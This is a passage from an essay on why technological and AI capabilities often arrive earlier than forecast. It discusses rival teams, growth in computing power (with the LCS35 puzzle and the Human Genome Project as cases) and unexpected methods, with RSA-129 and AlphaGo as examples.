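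With one prototype, the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50, or 58 months, and the expected cost is $90 million. With two, the chance that both designs are poor is 36%. The expected time falls to 50.8 months and the expected cost to $88 million, because the second prototype costs less than the expected savings from avoiding a poor design. A third prototype saves about four more months but raises the expected cost to nearly $91 million. Nelson judged three the best choice if each month saved was worth $1 million.

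Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three tries, this lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. The objection matters less to a forecaster than to a funder trying to save money, because rival laboratories don't usually wait for one another to fail before starting their own attempts.

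In Nelson's example, the plane takes at least 40 months however many prototypes are built, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 of development. The lognormal example has no such minimum, which is why a hundred teams seem to need barely a year. If a capability depends on a training run or a factory that can't be rushed, adding teams will at some point stop making the first success any earlier. The estimated date of that success depends mostly on how fast the luckiest teams can be, which is where there is the least evidence.

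The American atomic bomb project shows why a funder might want several approaches. Scherer recounts that officials at first backed five ways of producing the bomb's material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. Experts changed their ranking of the methods several times between 1940 and 1943. In late 1941, spinning the material in centrifuges looked like one of the best methods, but it proved unworkable at the time, and officials cancelled the centrifuge plant.

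A single funder can choose approaches that are likely to fail for different reasons, but laboratories that choose for themselves may all prefer the one that looks most promising. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The simple economics of research portfolios*, point out that the strategies for solving a scientific problem are often as public as the problem itself. This makes it easier for rivals to join in, but also more likely that they will try the same approach.

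### How many attempts a field has

Historians have long noticed that discoveries come in pairs, as when Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus. Lipton (2011), in *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos*, models proofs of a theorem as random arrivals, like buses, and assumes that researchers work in isolation. In the simplest such model, the average wait for the first proof is a tenth as long with ten equally able researchers as with one. Lipton notes that isolation was much more common before e-mail, and that little information crossed between East and West during the Cold War.

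Famous cases of two people making the same discovery don't show how common parallel attempts are, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery* reviews attempts to measure this more systematically. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone else had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, that implies about a 2.5% risk of being beaten on any one project. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first involved about 0.02% of patents.

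Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit each finished structure in a shared database that keeps it confidential until publication. These records are unusually good data because they show when two teams had unknowingly solved the same structure. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

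Parallel attempts are probably more common than these figures suggest, because the figures count mainly teams that finished at nearly the same time, and a team that hears it has lost may give up. In the example with ten independent teams, the median time is 2.4 years to the first success and 3.6 years to the second, so even a crowded field could produce few near-ties.

Important problems also attract far more people. Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an idea has a 2–3% chance each year of occurring to someone else, Clancy calculates, there is a better than even chance that nobody will rediscover it within twenty years. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%. The capabilities people forecast are usually ones many people already want, so they are more like the popular proteins than the average paper.

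Clancy thinks the discoveries least likely to have been made by someone else are those whose importance is clear only afterwards. In AI, dozens of laboratories may want the same capability, while the method that eventually makes it possible comes from one group working on something else. If that group had given up, all the laboratories might have been stuck.

Adding people doesn't always add attempts, either. The volunteers who factored RSA-129, a 129-digit number set as a codebreaking challenge, shared one calculation, so they count as a single attempt. Researchers who communicate tend to share methods, but isolating them doesn't guarantee more independent attempts at the same goal, because they may start pursuing different goals. In a study Clancy describes, the First World War cut scientists on opposite sides off from each other's journals, and the topics of their papers became less similar.

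Competition can also make each team work faster. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that scientists weigh the benefit of improving their work against the risk that someone will publish first. Their model predicts that the most promising projects attract the most entrants and are the most rushed. A capability may therefore arrive sooner in a crowded field even if every team has the same luck, though the first version may not be very good.

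### Whether forecasters already count the rivals

A forecaster who is asked when *any* group will build a sheet-folding robot may allow for rivals from the start. They might take the outside view and base the forecast on when similar capabilities arrived. Those dates already include the effect of rivals, because each is the date of the first success. In the example with ten independent teams, this forecaster would say 2.4 years and have no bias in either direction.

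A forecaster is more likely to make this mistake if they picture one leading laboratory and ask how long it will need. If they believe its five-year plan, the first success at 2.4 years comes 2.6 years earlier than forecast. If they correct the plan to eight years because projects run late, the forecast is 5.6 years too late. The correction still makes the forecast worse when the teams share three quarters of the variance, since the first success then comes at 4.3 years. In this example, eight years is a better forecast than five only if the teams share about 97% of the variance or more.

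Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely it was that a rival team would beat them to publication after they had submitted a paper. The average answer was 27%, but the true figure was about 3%. These experts greatly overestimated an "any" event, whereas the marble bets would suggest that people underestimate such events.

The biologists in the survey were judging a threat to their own careers, and people may exaggerate a threat for reasons unrelated to how they calculate its probability. A biologist who worries about rivals could still predict too late a date for somebody to solve the structure. But the survey does make it hard to assume that experts neglect parallel attempts just because gamblers misjudge the odds of drawing marbles. The second premise, that capability arrival depends partly on parallel attempts, is better supported than the third, that forecasters give those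 attempts too little weight.

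## Computing power that grows whether or not a project succeeds

A capability can become practical even if no new team starts working on it, because computers get cheaper. Suppose a program can translate a conversation, but to keep up with the speakers it needs 1,000 times as much computing power as anyone can afford. Once prices fall far enough, the program can translate live conversations without any change to its code.

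### Waiting for a threshold

Let *K* be the computing power a capability needs, as a multiple of what people can afford today, and let *d* be the number of years in which affordable computing power doubles. After *w* years it has grown by a factor of 2^(*w*/*d*). The capability arrives when that factor reaches *K*, so the wait is

*w* = *d* × log₂(*K*),

where log₂(*K*) is the number of doublings needed. Ten doublings make 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes almost exactly ten.

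| Computing needed (today = 1) | Years if it doubles every 2 years | Every 9 months | Every 6 months | Years at a constant yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 18 |
| 100 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 1,998 |

The last column shows the mistake of a forecaster who correctly expects computing power to double in the next two years, but then assumes it will keep rising by the same amount each year. For a capability that needs four times today's computing power, the forecast is only two years too late. For one that needs 1,000 times as much, the same assumption gives a forecast of 1,998 years. Few people would write that down, but they might well say the capability can't be achieved.

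Even a large error in *K* shifts the forecast by only a few doublings. If the forecaster's figure is ten times too high, the forecast is 3.3 doublings too late, which is 6.6 years if computing power doubles every two years and 2.5 years if it doubles every nine months. An error in *d* lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion.

The formula applies only if somebody has a method that will work given enough computing power. If nobody does, the capability has no *K*, and cheaper chips alone won't bring it closer.

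### Guessing how fast things grow

The forecaster in the last column is exaggerated, but people do badly underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue growing series of numbers by intuition. According to Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, most people took account of only about a fifth of the exponent. Someone with that bias treats a quantity that doubles every year as if it grew by about 15% a year. After ten years, they would expect it to be four times as large, when it would actually be about a thousand times as large. People who saw a graph instead of numbers did even worse.

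Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed", but the bias has appeared in many later experiments. Giving people a longer run of past figures doesn't improve their extrapolations, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The participants underestimated the growth by about 46%. Another group forecast cases fifteen days ahead, knowing that the number doubled every three days. Those who worked up to the answer in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than the estimates of those who guessed it directly.

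All these people were guessing an amount, but AI forecasters usually have to guess a date, which people seem to be much better at. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, told Swiss students about a country with 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day. Some students had to say how many cases there would be in 30 days. Their median answer was 15,000, but the true figure is about a million. Others had to say how long it would take to reach a million cases, and their median answer was 30 days, which is correct. The threshold formula applies to this question, with a *K* of about 1,027 and a doubling time of three days.

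Of the students who heard the daily growth rate, 42% overestimated the wait, compared with 21% of those who heard the doubling time instead. Being aware of the bias did little to prevent it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, report that most of the students who estimated amounts for the fast-growing disease guessed too low, although more than 80% said at the end of the study that most other people had guessed too low.

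People also forecast shrinking quantities better than growing ones. Timmers and Wagenaar showed students series of falling numbers and asked when each would reach a certain level. The correct year was always 1980, and at least three quarters of the answers were typically no later than 1982. The price of a calculation also falls, so a forecaster may do better to ask when a fixed amount of computing will cost $1 million than how much computing $1 million will buy in 2035.

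These experiments only modestly support the idea that forecasters underweight compute growth. But the students knew the growth rate and the threshold, whereas an AI forecaster has to estimate both, and experts have tended to underestimate growth in real technologies. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts of energy costs with the actual costs in 2019. Both experts and statistical models had underestimated progress in almost every technology, and the experts were further off.

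### A puzzle meant to last 35 years

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary by sealing a time capsule, to be opened when somebody solved LCS35, a puzzle by the cryptographer Ron Rivest. Rivest intended the puzzle to take about 35 years to solve.

The solver of the LCS35 puzzle starts with 2, squares it, divides the result by a particular 616-digit number and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps with the remainder, about 80 trillion times in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Rivest (2019) illustrates this in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months. Anyone who could find the prime factors of the 616-digit number could skip nearly all the work, but nobody found them.

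The code in *Program to create "Time-Lock Puzzle" for LCS35 Time Capsule* (Rivest, 1999) allows for faster computers when it calculates how many squarings the puzzle should require. It starts from 3,000 squarings a second, or about 95 billion in the first year. It then raises the speed by 22% a year up to 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that, and adds up the squarings over 35 years. A computer that stayed at its 1999 speed would have needed 842 years to do them all.

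Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, finished on 15 April 2019, fifteen years early, after running an ordinary consumer processor for about three years and three months. It averaged roughly 780,000 squarings a second, about thirteen times the speed that Rivest's figures implied for 2016, when Fabrot started. Less than four weeks later, a team called Cryptophage also finished, after only two months of computing. It used an FPGA, a chip that its owner can reconfigure for a single job, and a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk. Together they achieved about 15 million squarings a second, some 200 times what Rivest had allowed for.

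In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest said that nobody had found a way round the 80 trillion squarings, but that the computing resources needed for each one had fallen "by much more than I predicted". Better hardware was only part of the reason. Some of the thirteenfold gap probably existed on the day Rivest set the puzzle, because he had timed a program in Java, a fairly slow language for such work at the time, while Fabrot used GMP, a fast arithmetic library that already existed in 1999.

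Fabrot lost nothing by starting almost seventeen years late. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* explains why, using the example of researchers who must buy one computer and run one long calculation on it. If the speed they can buy doubles every eighteen months, they finish soonest by waiting to buy until the latest machine could do the calculation in about 26 months. Someone who started Fabrot's calculation on a computer bought in 1999 and never replaced the machine would still have had more than eight centuries to go when Fabrot finished.

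Rivest didn't know that anybody was working on the puzzle. *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a talk he gave that May, mentions a third person who was close to a solution. The rivals couldn't speed up one another's squarings, but each had a separate chance to start at a good time with good equipment, and only one of them had to succeed for the capsule to be opened.

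### The Human Genome Project

Unlike LCS35, the Human Genome Project had a team and a schedule, so it is a harder case for the view that projects run late and only capabilities come early. It began in October 1990 as a fifteen-year plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, more than two years early and under budget.

By the autumn of 1998, after more than half the planned time, laboratories had finished only about 6% of the genome sequence. At that average pace, the whole job would have taken about 130 years. The planners had expected a slow start, because they meant to spend the first years mapping the genome and finding cheaper ways to read it.

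Cheaper sequencing methods did arrive during the Human Genome Project. In 1998 the project's leaders set a target of producing 500 million letters of finished DNA sequence a year for less than 25 cents each. By late 2002 their laboratories could produce 1.4 billion a year for less than 9 cents each, enough to cover the entire genome in a little over two years. Much of the improvement came from automated machines that read DNA in thin glass tubes and needed far less attention from technicians.

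The project had also gained a rival in May 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon called Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. That autumn the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

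Competition probably explains most of the hurry over the draft. The promised date moved up by about a year and a half within six months, which is hard to explain by better machines alone. Competition explains the finished sequence less well, because Celera never tried to produce one. After June 2000 the public laboratories had nobody to race to a finished sequence, and they still met the 2003 date. Celera's three-year promise itself depended on the new machines, which a sister company made. Without them, the project would have had no credible rival and probably would not have finished early. If Celera had not competed, the project might well still have used the machines to finish before 2005, but with a later draft.

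The 2003 sequence was complete only under the project leaders' definition, which allowed for gaps. It left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time couldn't read. Another group of scientists filled in nearly all of the missing part only in 2022, so under a stricter definition the project would have finished seventeen years late.

The genome project shows that a project can finish early when an input gets cheaper faster than the planners assumed. A kitchen renovation would also finish early if the work of tiling halved every two years.

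### Where the growth comes from

The project helped lower sequencing costs by paying for research on new machines and by buying so many of them, so the growth was not entirely independent of the project. Growth in computing power may likewise depend partly on the AI projects that use it.

For most of AI's history, people outside the field, such as office workers and video-game players, paid for faster computers by buying the chips. In 2012 researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current AI boom, on two graphics cards made for games. If the project had failed, the next generation of cards would still have appeared.

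That is no longer true. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an October 2026 entry in the *Data Insights* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI says that surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Buyers wanted more chips because these systems had impressed them.

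Computing at individual companies has grown even faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Investors probably would not have provided that money if the models had stopped improving.

Whether compute growth is exogenous therefore depends on whose effort is being forecast. For a small laboratory building a sheet-folding robot, nearly all of the growth is exogenous, because the laboratory can fail completely without affecting next year's chips. For the field as a whole, much of the growth results from the progress being forecast.

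When growth in computing power depends on results, capabilities can arrive further from the forecast date in either direction. Suppose a capability needs 100 times today's computing power, and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. The wait should be five years. If an impressive result at the end of the first year brings one year of sixfold growth, like that of 2023, the total wait falls to 4.1 years. If disappointing results scare off investors instead, and computing power only doubles every two years from then on, the total wait rises to 11.6 years. Capability arrival still depends on growth in computing power, but forecasters cannot assume that this growth will continue regardless of results.

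### When growth slows

Forecasters also have to choose which kind of growth to put into the formula. The wait for a thousandfold increase is quite different depending on which of Epoch AI's measures they use.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Wait for 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 7.5 years |
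| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | 5.8 years |
| Computing used to train notable models, since 2010 | 4.1× | 6 months | 4.9 years |
| Computing used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5 months | 4.3 years |

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives the figure for all chips, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the one for notable models, and Epoch AI's summary of its own findings gives the one for language models. Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips because companies have put a rising share of the chips into their largest runs. That share can't rise forever, since no run can use more chips than exist. Anyone who projects fivefold growth far into the future will eventually predict dates that are too early.

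*Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the growth in computing power used for training mainly to larger machines, some with hardware that costs billions of dollars. Prices can keep falling without anybody spending more, but larger machines need larger budgets. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. The companies can borrow the difference for a while. There are some signs that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds them statistically inconclusive and suggests they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

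If growth in computing power slows, capabilities arrive later than the formula predicts. Suppose a forecaster expects computing power to double every nine months indefinitely, but after three years the doubling time lengthens to two years. A capability that needs 16 times today's computing power arrives on time, just before the slowdown. One that needs 32 times as much arrives after 5 years instead of 3.75, and one that needs 1,000 times as much takes almost 15 years instead of 7.5.

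*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. It assumes that growth in this length will stay proportional to growth in computing power, as in the past, so halving one halves the other. It takes future computing power from OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, and holds growth at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. The slowdown causes the longest delays for the longest tasks and the highest standards of reliability, because those milestones fall furthest into the slow period. The result depends heavily on the assumed proportion, since a better method could let AI systems complete longer tasks without extra computing power.

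### Forecasters who knew about faster computers

AI researchers have known for decades that computers were improving, and many of them still expected too much too soon. This is a serious objection to treating compute growth as a reason to expect capabilities to arrive earlier than forecast.

The formula suggests that forecasters may have underestimated how much computing power a capability needs. Suppose a forecaster thinks it needs 100 times today's computing power, and that computing power doubles every two years. The forecast is then about 13 years. If computing power instead doubles every year, but the capability needs a million times today's power, it arrives after about 20 years. That is nearly seven years late, even though the forecaster also underestimated how fast computing power would grow.

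Rivest couldn't misjudge the amount of work, because he had chosen the number of squarings, *K*, himself. Only the speed of the computation could surprise him. The genome project's planners also knew roughly how many letters they had to read, so the main surprise was how far the cost of reading them fell. An AI forecaster rarely knows how much computing a capability will take, and the early researchers seem to have guessed far too low.

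Rivest's example shows that a forecaster can know about growth and still give it too little weight. He was an expert and took his growth rates from the semiconductor industry's roadmaps, but he was still off by fifteen years. A forecaster can make both his mistake about speed and the early researchers' mistake about difficulty in the same forecast.

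## Methods the forecasters did not expect

Fabrot solved Rivest's puzzle early without any shortcut. Other problems have fallen early because somebody found a way to avoid most of the work.

### What an extra route can do

Suppose people know three ways to build the sheet-folding robot, and a forecaster correctly predicts when the earliest of them will succeed. A fourth way that nobody has thought of may produce the robot before that date. If the fourth way is slower or never works, the robot still arrives on the forecast date.

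A capability arrives as soon as any method succeeds, so an unexpected method can make it arrive earlier than the known routes would, but not later. Suppose a forecaster considers only the known routes, judges them correctly, and gives the median date for the first of them to succeed. There is a 50% chance that a known route has succeeded by that date. If there is also an independent 20% chance that an unexpected method has succeeded by then, the chance that the capability has arrived is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. The capability is then more likely to arrive before the forecast date than after it, even though most new ideas fail.

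This holds only if work on the known methods continues as before. A fashionable new idea that fails can delay a capability by drawing people away from an old idea that would have worked.

Unforeseen obstacles can outweigh the gain from unexpected methods, as they can with rivals and cheaper chips. Let *p* be the true chance that a known route has succeeded by the forecast date, and *q* the chance that an unlisted one has. Early arrival is more likely than late arrival only if (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), the chance that neither has succeeded, is less than one half. The forecaster believes that *p* is 50%, but overlooked obstacles may have made it lower.

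| Chance that an unlisted route has succeeded | Known routes' chance at which early and late arrival are equally likely |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 0% |

If *q* is 20% and obstacles have cut *p* to 30%, the capability has only a 44% chance of arriving by the forecast date. The argument therefore shows which way forecasts err only when forecasters allow for obstacles better than for new routes.

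That condition is easiest to meet when the known method is slow but certain to work. Anyone can factor a number by trying every possible divisor, and no hidden obstacle will stop them, though it may take longer than the age of the universe. The condition is much harder to meet when the known method might not work, as with self-driving cars, which were delayed by unforeseen obstacles.

### RSA-129

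In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in Scientific American printed a message encrypted with RSA, a new code by Rivest and two colleagues. Anyone who could split the 129-digit number RSA-129 into its two prime factors could read the message and win $100. Rivest had estimated that factoring a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years with the best method known. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, reports that the inventors were confident nobody would ever recover the message. Atkins and his team recovered it in April 1994 and used it as the title of their paper.

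Rivest estimated the work that one method would need, which isn't strictly a forecast of a date. The mathematician Richard Guy had made such a forecast the year before, writing that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored ordinary 80-digit numbers before the end of the century. By the spring of 1994, researchers had factored numbers of 116, 120 and 129 digits.

Atkins and colleagues used a method called the quadratic sieve, which searches for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target number. If the target is 1,649, for example, 41² leaves a remainder of 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 itself leaves 114, the difference 114 − 80 = 34 is likely to share a factor with 1,649. Both are divisible by 17, and 1,649 is 17 × 97. For RSA-129,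 the team collected 8.4 million such partial results and then spent 45 hours on a parallel supercomputer finding combinations whose remainders multiplied to a square. The first three combinations were useless, and the fourth gave the factors.

Faster machines explain none of the gap between 40 quadrillion years and the result. Rivest had assumed a computer that could multiply two 125-digit numbers, and take the remainder after dividing by a third, in a billionth of a second. No such computer existed even in 1994. Atkins and colleagues worked out how long various combinations of method and machine would have needed:

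| Method | Machine | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Best known in 1977, by Rivest's estimate | Rivest's imaginary computer | 40 quadrillion years |
| Elliptic curve method | Rivest's imaginary computer | 2 months |
| Quadratic sieve | Rivest's imaginary computer | Less than a day |
| Quadratic sieve | One older workstation (Sun 3/50) | 1,100 years |
| Quadratic sieve | One newer workstation (Sparc 10) | 120 years |
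| Quadratic sieve | More than 1,600 machines and several supercomputers | Less than 220 days |

On the imaginary computer, better methods alone made the job more than 10¹⁹ times faster. Rivest could not remember how he got his figure, but he may have miscounted the zeros, since the method he probably had in mind would have needed about 4 quadrillion years. If so, the gain from better methods was about 10¹⁸.

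Machines and volunteers help explain why the answer came in 1994 rather than some years later. Moving from the older workstation to the newer one cut the time about ninefold, and sharing the work among all the machines cut it another 200-fold. Some 600 volunteers supplied about 80% of the partial results, and the supercomputers supplied the rest. At the same rate, the supercomputers alone would have needed about three years. The project could therefore have succeeded a couple of years later without the volunteers, but it could not have succeeded with only the 1977 method.

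The RSA inventors' own paper, published in 1978, gave a formula for the speed of a faster method developed by Richard Schroeppel. Taken literally, the formula implies that the imaginary computer would take about 19 years to factor RSA-129. Atkins and colleagues warn against this reading because the formula leaves out a term that nobody knows how to calculate. Even so, Rivest's estimate was out of date almost as soon as Gardner printed it in 1977, and Rivest could have improved it greatly by asking a colleague who knew about Schroeppel's method.

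### Computer Go before AlphaGo

The old method was certain to work on RSA-129 eventually, but nobody knew whether existing methods would ever beat the best players at the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. A player often has more than 250 possible moves, and even experts find it hard to say how far ahead a player is. Chess programs could look ahead and judge the resulting positions by counting the pieces, but Go programs had no measure that simple.

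Go programs improved slowly, taking more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. *Notch one more for computers* reports that in 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, The New York Times suggested that Go might take another hundred years or longer.

Other forecasters expected it much sooner. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from the trend in programs' playing strength that they would overtake people in about four years. The trend was steep at the time, with the program Zen rising from 1-dan, a good amateur grade, in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012).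 But in 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told Wired that beating the top players would take "maybe ten years".

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of the previous decade, four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date | Compared with March 2016 |
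|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | The New York Times | About 2097 or later | At least 81 years early |
| 2007 | Hsu | By 2017 | Inside the limit |
| 2011 | Yamashita | About 2015 | About a year late |
| 2014 | Coulom | About 2024 | About 8 years early |

Hsu gave an outer limit, not a median, so meeting it doesn't count as an early arrival. His date was right, but he expected a computer to master Go through the same brute-force search that Deep Blue had used for chess, examining perhaps a trillion positions a second. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its first professional match than Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov.

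### How AlphaGo worked

By 2014 most strong Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program takes a possible move and plays the rest of the game at random many times. If 73% of the random games after one move end in a win and only 54% do after another, the first move looks better. The program then spends more time on the promising moves, building a tree of replies and counter-replies.

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, explained that random play let a program avoid judging positions altogether. Programs had improved rapidly after about 2005, when researchers first tried the method on Go, and then more slowly. The three researchers expected random play, with "a dash of knowledge" added, to reach the level of human grandmasters eventually, but they gave no date.

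AlphaGo kept the tree search but added the judgement that they had recommended skipping. It used neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections:

1. A *policy network* learned from records of people's games on an online server to predict which moves a good player would consider, and improved by playing against itself.
2. A *value network* learned from 30 million self-played games to estimate which side would win from a given position.
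3. During a game, the policy network narrowed the tree to a few plausible moves, and the value network judged positions without the search having to continue to the end of the game.

AlphaGo's value network took a week to train on 50 graphics chips. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, it was the first strong way to evaluate Go positions, something people had thought impossible.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result the following January. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, David Fotland, who had written a Go program, called the jump in strength "completely unexpected and unprecedented". In the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016), one expert described AlphaGo as the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search, so forecasters had expected only one of the two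 methods it combined.

The other half, a neural network that learned from professional games, had been public for over a year. In December 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported one that won 86% of its games against the traditional program Gnu Go without using search, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Gnu Go was a weak opponent, but the result was a reason to revise a forecast made in spring 2014.

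### Whether the experts were surprised

Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, objected in February 2016 that nobody had rigorously surveyed expert opinion on Go. People who said that experts had expected to wait another decade were citing experts selectively. In early 2015, Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling had said five years at most. Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, recalled that specialists at a meeting at about the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

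Google's AlphaGo team had 15 to 20 people, whereas Facebook had one or two working on a rival program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. The smallest version, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen. Additional hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, so an unexpected method explains only part of its success.

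Money and chips do not fully explain AlphaGo's success. Brundage pointed out that even without its tree search, AlphaGo beat every earlier program that had one. Facebook's program, which also combined a neural network with search, had improved by two or three grades within months. If DeepMind had never tried, someone else would probably have succeeded with the same methods, perhaps a few years later.

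Brundage's objection weakens the Go case as evidence that experts generally underrate new methods. Coulom did underrate them, or the effort that would go into them, but Yamashita's forecast was slightly too early and Bowling's limit was comfortably right. Four or five opinions that people happened to remember can't show which error was typical.

### Why projects get the bad surprises

Most surprises in a kitchen renovation are unwelcome because the builder can rarely drop a job from the list but may have to add one, such as replacing a rotten floor under the old cabinets. A better way of laying floors might appear during the work, but the builder has already bought the materials and will probably carry on as planned.

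Once the RSA-129 project had fixed its method, its estimates were off by small amounts, mostly in the direction that lateness bias predicts. Before starting, the team expected to need about 8 million partial results, and it needed about 8.2 million. An extrapolation from an earlier factorization had put the computing at about 4,200 mips-years (a mips-year is a year's work by a machine that executes a million instructions a second), and the job took somewhere between 4,000 and 6,000. The team also had to adapt its program to many kinds of computer, and it nearly ran out of disk space. In January 1994 an overflowing disk corrupted about three weeks of data, which the team luckily had in another form.

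A newer method, the number field sieve, was probably already faster for numbers of that size, according to experiments at about the time of the project. The team had little reason to switch because it already had millions of partial results from the quadratic sieve. Researchers starting a new factorization could use the newer method, and Atkins and colleagues suspected that theirs would be the last big factorization by the quadratic sieve.

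A field can also be slow to drop a method that is failing. Hsu recounts that computer-chess researchers spent about thirty years, from the late 1940s, trying to make programs consider only the moves a person would find sensible. No program got past the level of an ordinary tournament player until brute-force search took over in the late 1970s. All the research groups were free to switch, but most believed that machines should think as people do. When Hsu applied the lesson to Go, he backed brute force, but a program that had learned from people's moves won.

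### Allowing for methods nobody has listed

After factoring RSA-129, Atkins and colleagues estimated that factoring a 512-bit number, with about 155 digits, would take between 500,000 and a million mips-years with the quadratic sieve. They presented this as an estimate for one old, well-understood method, and advised against firmly predicting how hard such numbers would be to factor. In 1999 another team factored a 512-bit number with the number field sieve, using about 8,000 mips-years.

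When a known method is sure to work, the date it implies is an upper limit. Forecasters could label it as one and put their median earlier, though it is difficult to decide how much earlier.

Forecasters could take the outside view and count how often people solved past problems with methods that nobody had listed beforehand. Suppose the known methods for reaching some capability together have a 5% chance of succeeding each year, which gives a median wait of 13.5 years. Suppose also that a historian finds 20 comparable problems that took a combined 200 years to solve, and that 10 of them were solved with unlisted methods. That is one for every 20 years, or about 5% a year. Adding this 5% to the forecast halves the median wait, to 6.8 years.

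But the historian has left out the problems that nobody solved. If another 30 had each been open for 20 years, they would add 600 years of waiting and no successes. The rate would fall to 10 in 800 years, or 1.25% a year, and the median wait would be 10.9 years. RSA-129 and Go are famous because somebody succeeded, so a list of famous cases will make unexpected methods look much more common than they are. The historian should also count how often a listed route turned out not to work, because otherwise the forecast will include only the surprises that shorten the wait.

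Even an honest count of unexpected methods would depend on who had listed the expected ones beforehand and what they had included. For example, a list of routes to superhuman Go written in spring 2014 might well have left out neural networks, but one written in January 2015 should have included them.

Yamashita's approach does not need a list. A trend in playing strength already includes the effect of past surprises, such as the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search, so extending it assumes that new methods will keep appearing at about the same rate. But the forecast depends on the period the forecaster chooses. Progress in Go slowed after 2011, and Brundage thought an extrapolation from early 2015 would probably have given a later date than Yamashita's, though not ten years or more.

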